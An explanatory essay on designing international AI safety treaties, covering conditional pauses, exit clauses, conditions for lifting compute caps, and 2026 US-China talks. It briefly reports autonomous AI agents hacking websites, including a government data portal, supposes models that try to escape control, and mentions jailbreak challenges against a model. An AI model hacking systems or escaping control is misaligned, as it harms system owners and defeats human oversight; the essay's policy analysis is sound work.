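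*International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, describes several lighter forms of agreement, including the framework convention, in which states first accept broad aims and then negotiate specific duties in later protocols. The 1992 UN climate convention worked this way. The legal scholars Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos recommend the same approach for AI because it allows firm duties where governments agree and leaves the others vague. They would list the planned protocols at the start, with dates for negotiating them, so that the vague duties do not stay vague.

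Other researchers think any new treaty is unrealistic for now. They would rely on voluntary standards, declarations and cooperation among existing bodies, and hope these lead to binding rules later. This approach needs no ratification, but a state can ignore a voluntary standard whenever it becomes inconvenient.

The political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues propose an agreement with few duties but a trade penalty. An international organisation would certify that a state's AI rules met agreed standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The review cites a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. A short list of duties with a penalty may change behaviour more than a long list without one.

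### Duties that begin when danger appears

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers could still train models above a compute threshold, but only under supervision. Government AI safety institutes, which already test some frontier models, would examine each model during its development, with access to its internal workings if necessary. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. If an institute found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the developer's home state would have to ensure that development paused.

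How much a government expects to lose by signing then depends partly on how likely it thinks a pause is. Suppose a pause would set each of two governments back 8 units. One doubts the danger and puts the chance of a pause at 5%, so it expects to lose 0.4. The other puts the chance at 50% and expects to lose 4, but it also believes the pause might prevent a catastrophe. Both could sign while disagreeing about how dangerous AI is, which they could hardly do with an immediate cap.

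A reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's online summary of the treaty raised the familiar objection that dominant states resist giving up their advantages or accepting what they see as a disproportionate burden. The condition partly answers this, because the leader gives up little until an institute finds an unacceptable risk. But after such a finding, the sceptical government's loss would rise from an expected 0.4 to an actual 8. That government would then have a strong reason to dispute the finding, and the proposal leaves enforcement to the states themselves.

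Such disputes would be hard to settle with current tests. The results can change with the wording of the questions, and nobody can list every way in which a model might cause harm. The British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. Suppose 2% of the models above the threshold are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would correctly flag 16, miss four dangerous ones, and wrongly flag 98. A government that had to stop its leading company could truthfully say that about 86% of such findings were false alarms.

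The institutes may not trust each other either. Security rules may limit each institute's most thorough tests to models from its own country, so the states would have to accept one another's results. China would be relying on an American agency to stop an American company, and vice versa. The treaty allows inspections by an international body. These would help to show that a paused company had stopped, but would not settle whether it should have to stop.

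### A fixed term

A government that is unsure about the danger may accept a temporary cap but refuse a permanent one. Suppose each five-year period under a cap is worth +6 to the government if frontier AI is very dangerous and −4 if it is not, and the government puts the chance of danger at 30%. One period is then worth 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 4 = −1, and a ten-year agreement is worth −2. But a government that expects to learn the truth within five years can sign for five years and renew only if the danger is real. This option is worth −1 + 0.3 × 6 = +0.8, so the government signs.

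This depends on the rival renewing as well. If the government thinks there is only an even chance of that, it values the agreement at −0.1 and refuses. Finke points out that a short term could also let developers who expect the limits to lapse spend the last months preparing for larger training runs, and let opponents concentrate their lobbying on the renewal decision. In Gan's example, a pause also becomes harder to enforce towards its end because both sides have more compute by then.

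### The right to leave

Most arms control treaties have the same "supreme interests" exit clause as the two AI drafts, and each member decides for itself whether events justify using it.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice required | Has a member left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | Yes, the United States in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | No |
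| START (1991) | 15 years | 6 months | No |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | No, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date | 1 year, after the first 3 years | Yes, the United States |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 12 months | No |

(The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice under its Article X, although Finke gives six.)

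Members have rarely used these withdrawal clauses, but the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles, had only two parties and so ended when the United States left. The 2017 nuclear ban has an unusual rule that a state cannot complete its withdrawal while it is fighting a war, which is when a government might most want to leave. However, no state with nuclear weapons has joined the ban.

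A state could sometimes leave a treaty even if it had no exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot withdraw from such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. But a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can sometimes justify leaving. Finke thinks this might apply if a non-member gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

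An exit clause helps the state that might use it but makes its partners less reliable. Suppose an agreement is worth 6 to a state if it lasts, and −10 if its rival leaves with a head start. With no exit clause, the state puts the chance of that at 2%, so the agreement is worth 0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 10 = 5.68. With the clause, the state gains a further 2 from knowing that it can leave too, but its rival is now more likely to go. If the rival's chance of leaving is *v*, the agreement is worth:

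6 × (1 − *v*) − 10 × *v* + 2 = 8 − 16*v*

This is better than 5.68 only if *v* is below 14.5%. A state will want the exit clause if it trusts its rival, but not if it expects its rival to use the clause. In the worst case, one state would refuse to join without an exit clause for itself, and its rival would refuse to join any agreement that contains one.

### How would the restrictions end?

Finke examined eight treaty regimes, including most of those in the table, the Washington Naval Treaty and the ozone agreements. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly cover states that want to leave early. That may be acceptable for a ban on biological weapons, which few people ever want to lift. But most supporters of a compute cap want AI development to continue once it is safe, and a government may not want to accept the cap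 without knowing what would lift it.

Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing a cap by four tests:

- accuracy, meaning whether the condition shows that the risks are really under control, even if companies try to manipulate it;
- verifiability, meaning whether everyone can tell that it has been met;
- sovereignty, meaning how much freedom it leaves each state;
- precedent, meaning whether similar conditions have worked before.

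He considers accuracy the most important, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The grades below are his own judgements.

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A date passes | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state cites extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
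| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and preparedness have advanced | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Progress in safety would track the danger better than any other condition for relaxing a treaty's limits, but it is hard to write into a treaty. A council of experts could decide when progress was sufficient, though governments might disagree with it about which risks matter. A practical test could replace the council's judgement, such as requiring developers to build a capable model that nobody could trick into giving harmful answers. In one set of trials, testers spent about 3,000 hours without finding a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developer opened a similar challenge to the public, several people found such methods within five days. A treaty that relied on the earlier result would have relaxed its limits too soon.

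The absence of incidents is easier to check, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose. The absence of incidents would also be weak evidence that the models developers wanted to build next would be safe, since the models in use under the cap would be less capable.

Finke recommends deciding the conditions later because nobody yet knows the right ones. The cap would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes control. If the member states could not agree on them, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. After extraordinary events, any state could withdraw with four months' notice.

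Finke bases the four-month notice period on how long it takes to build a data centre. In his scenario, a non-member that is far behind buys enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a site for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when building began would be free to respond by the time the site opened. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 agreements. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

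This reasoning works for an outsider that has to build a data centre, but not for a member that already has several. Under a cap that let companies keep their chips, the United States or China could prepare quietly, give notice, and begin training on the day the notice ended. The four months' notice would still give the other country some warning. The MIRI draft would require twelve months' notice and make the departing state disable its large clusters, but a state that feared an outsider would be less willing to accept such a long wait.

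It also matters what happens if the members disagree after five years. In Finke's version, an extension requires agreement, so a state that wants the cap to end can veto an extension, and the other members might have to offer concessions each time. If the cap continued unless everyone agreed to lift it, the most cautious state would have the veto instead. A country that expects to be behind in five years and to want the freedom to catch up would probably sign only Finke's version.

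### What the United States and China have agreed

The agreements so far are much weaker than any of these proposals. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which match closely. The dialogue commits the two countries to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. It doesn't require either country to limit training, open a data centre to inspectors or change its policy.

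The channel could be useful in an emergency. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If American agents similarly got into Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might think it was under deliberate attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But the governments have not defined an "incident" or said who would answer a call. After the November summit, The Straits Times still reported that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore such a mechanism. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the September summit in Washington also produced a plan for a separate memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries.

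Before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. But the main result he announced afterwards was an agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In its more general account, China promised more cooperation on AI, with no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place as a separate meeting.

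By Downs's standard, the military pledge is probably shallow. Neither government is likely to want a machine to start a war without its approval, so the pledge may require little change. It does not define a major operation or specify how much a person must do, so an officer who approves a computer's target list in a few seconds is arguably "involved". Neither side can check the other's compliance. The pledge also would not affect the training of frontier models.

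The White House accord is even less binding internationally. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Trump and the heads of leading American technology companies signed it on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it might lose some public trust but would face no legal penalty. It places no duty on China. If the companies gave an outside auditor enough access, the auditor could still develop methods that a treaty could later adopt.

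### Are modest steps a beginning or a distraction?

Supporters of modest steps argue that no others are available. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future, and the Carnegie Endowment's rejection of a grand bargain supports the same conclusion. Chan adds that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks. This is plausible, because talks do not require him to give up that lead. But the same confidence makes him less likely to accept a cap.

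Modest agreements can also create working relationships between officials. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity for officials to settle disputes without involving their presidents. Officials who have exchanged accurate information about small incidents may find it easier to discuss inspections. These relationships matter more now that Trump is weaker at home. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and one analyst in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* thinks this leaves him less room to deliver what he has promised. Contacts between officials could outlast his presidency, although a new administration could end them.

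An agreement's effect on later negotiations can matter more than its direct effect. Suppose a strict cap would cut the probability of catastrophe by 10 percentage points and has a 10% chance of adoption, an expected cut of 1 point. A reporting agreement would cut it by only 0.5 points but has a 60% chance of adoption. If the reporting agreement raised the later chance of a strict cap to 15%, pursuing it first would give an expected cut of 1.6 points:

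0.6 × (0.5 + 0.15 × 10) + 0.4 × (0.10 × 10) = 1.6

But if leaders claimed that reporting had solved the problem and the chance of a cap fell to 5%, the expected cut would again be 1 point, and the reporting agreement would have achieved nothing overall. Nobody has good evidence about which effect is larger for AI. The ozone treaties began with a weak agreement that led to a strong one, but the climate treaties are a less encouraging example.

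Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* that by the time governments want a strict agreement, they may no longer be able to enforce one. He lists 15 ways they could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how reversible each would be.

| Reversibility | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 4 | States refuse inspections; AI companies have too much influence |
| Difficult to reverse | 6 | Too many untracked chips; training methods that use many small sites; society depends on AI |
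| Almost impossible to reverse | 5 | Better algorithms; a catastrophically dangerous model exists or has spread |

Three of the four reversible problems are political, while all five nearly irreversible ones are technical. A government can accept inspections that it refused a year earlier, but researchers cannot unlearn a better algorithm. A cap is politically impossible today, but that is a weak reason to postpone preparing for one. Barnett also thinks nobody will be able to see the point of no return in advance. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, and developers don't know what a model will be able to do until they train it.

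He therefore recommends steps that keep a strict agreement possible without limiting AI now. Governments would find existing stocks of AI chips, require new chips to report their location, and encourage small users to rent computing power rather than buy chips. They would fund research into ways of telling whether a chip is training a model or running one. They would require AI companies to report their models' abilities, and they would tell rival governments where their own large data centres are. Scholefield and colleagues similarly want cloud companies to identify their customers and report how much compute each customer uses. Each country could do much of this alone, without a treaty.

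A simple formula shows why these steps might be worth their cost. Let *a* be the chance each year that the main governments become willing to accept a strict cap, if they were not willing before. Let *s* be the chance that enforcement remains possible through each year. The chance that they become willing while a cap is still enforceable is:

*a* × *s* / (1 − (1 − *a*) × *s*)

If *a* is 15% and *s* is 80%, the result is about 38%. Preparations that raised *s* to 90% would increase it to about 57%. Without preparations, doubling *a*, the governments' willingness, to 30% a year would increase it to only about 55%. Doing both would increase it to about 73%. These inputs are guesses, and Barnett does not estimate any probabilities. His ratings of reversibility are also judgements. Some trends, such as better inspection technology, could instead make an agreement more feasible.

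Current American policy partly follows Barnett's advice. He favours strict export controls on chip-making machines, because a cap is easier to enforce if few places can make AI chips. According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Trump has said he will not allow American companies to build data centres overseas. This would keep more chips where one government can find them. But Trump also acknowledged that China will develop its own chips if the United States refuses to supply them. Bessent says China has ordered few of the American H200 chips it is allowed to buy while it tries to build its own industry, which he thinks is many years behind. If that industry succeeds, enforcing a future cap will require China's cooperation to track chips that other countries had no part in making.

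Preparations could also provoke the behaviour they are meant to prevent. Barnett warns that a state expecting a ban might stockpile chips. A government could reduce this risk by presenting chip registers as a measure against smuggling, which they also are, but rivals would probably realise that the registers also prepare for a ban.

### What could a crisis change?

Scholefield and colleagues accept that the public and policymakers may support a treaty only after AI has caused concrete harm. They recommend that companies report incidents, so that smaller harms can serve as a warning before a larger one. The summer's hacking incidents, an early example of such warnings, helped put AI safety on the agenda of two summits, and prominent people in technology and politics called for stricter rules. The two governments responded with talks and a communication channel, while Trump continued to reject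 any slowdown. If these incidents are a guide, a cap would become acceptable only after something considerably worse.

Finke takes hope from nuclear history. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at one in three or higher, and within a few years many states had agreed to international inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Fear of nuclear war probably helped. But the treaty requires those inspections only of states without nuclear weapons, so the United States and the Soviet Union did not have to accept them. Barnett's example, the START treaties, is closer to a compute cap because they let the two countries inspect each other's nuclear sites. But the countries signed the first of these treaties in 1991, almost 30 years after the missile crisis, when relations between them had greatly improved, so fear alone had not been enough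 to bring about mutual inspections.

The type of crisis would matter as much as its size. If a laboratory in each country found that its own model had tried to escape control, both governments would learn that the technology is dangerous to whoever builds it. If AI agents from one country damaged the other's power grid, the victim might see this as an attack and speed up its own programme. Barnett thinks a war between the United States and China would make even basic talks impossible and could increase the pressure to build more advanced AI.

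A crisis could also come too late for a cap on training to help. Suppose a terrorist group used a stolen model to make a biological weapon. Governments might then accept much stricter limits, but the model would still exist and could run on a handful of chips. To control its use, governments would have to monitor small clusters everywhere, which would be much more expensive and intrusive than monitoring the large sites used for training.

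Less dramatic evidence might persuade governments earlier. The researcher Luca Righetti suggests designing tests that would clearly convince policymakers if a model failed them, such as a randomised trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a biological weapon. The trial could use harmless substitutes for the dangerous steps. Finke proposes surveying AI experts in the United States and China about which risks they take seriously. This might reveal agreement that the two governments have not noticed. Such evidence would do more to persuade a government that doubts the danger than one that mainly distrusts its rival.

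Even if governments suddenly became willing to agree, they would need time to carry out the agreement. The MIRI draft allows 120 days just to find and move the large chip clusters. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would increase by about 70% in that time. An existing chip register could save much of the delay. So could a treaty text in which both governments had already accepted duties that would take effect only when there were signs of danger.
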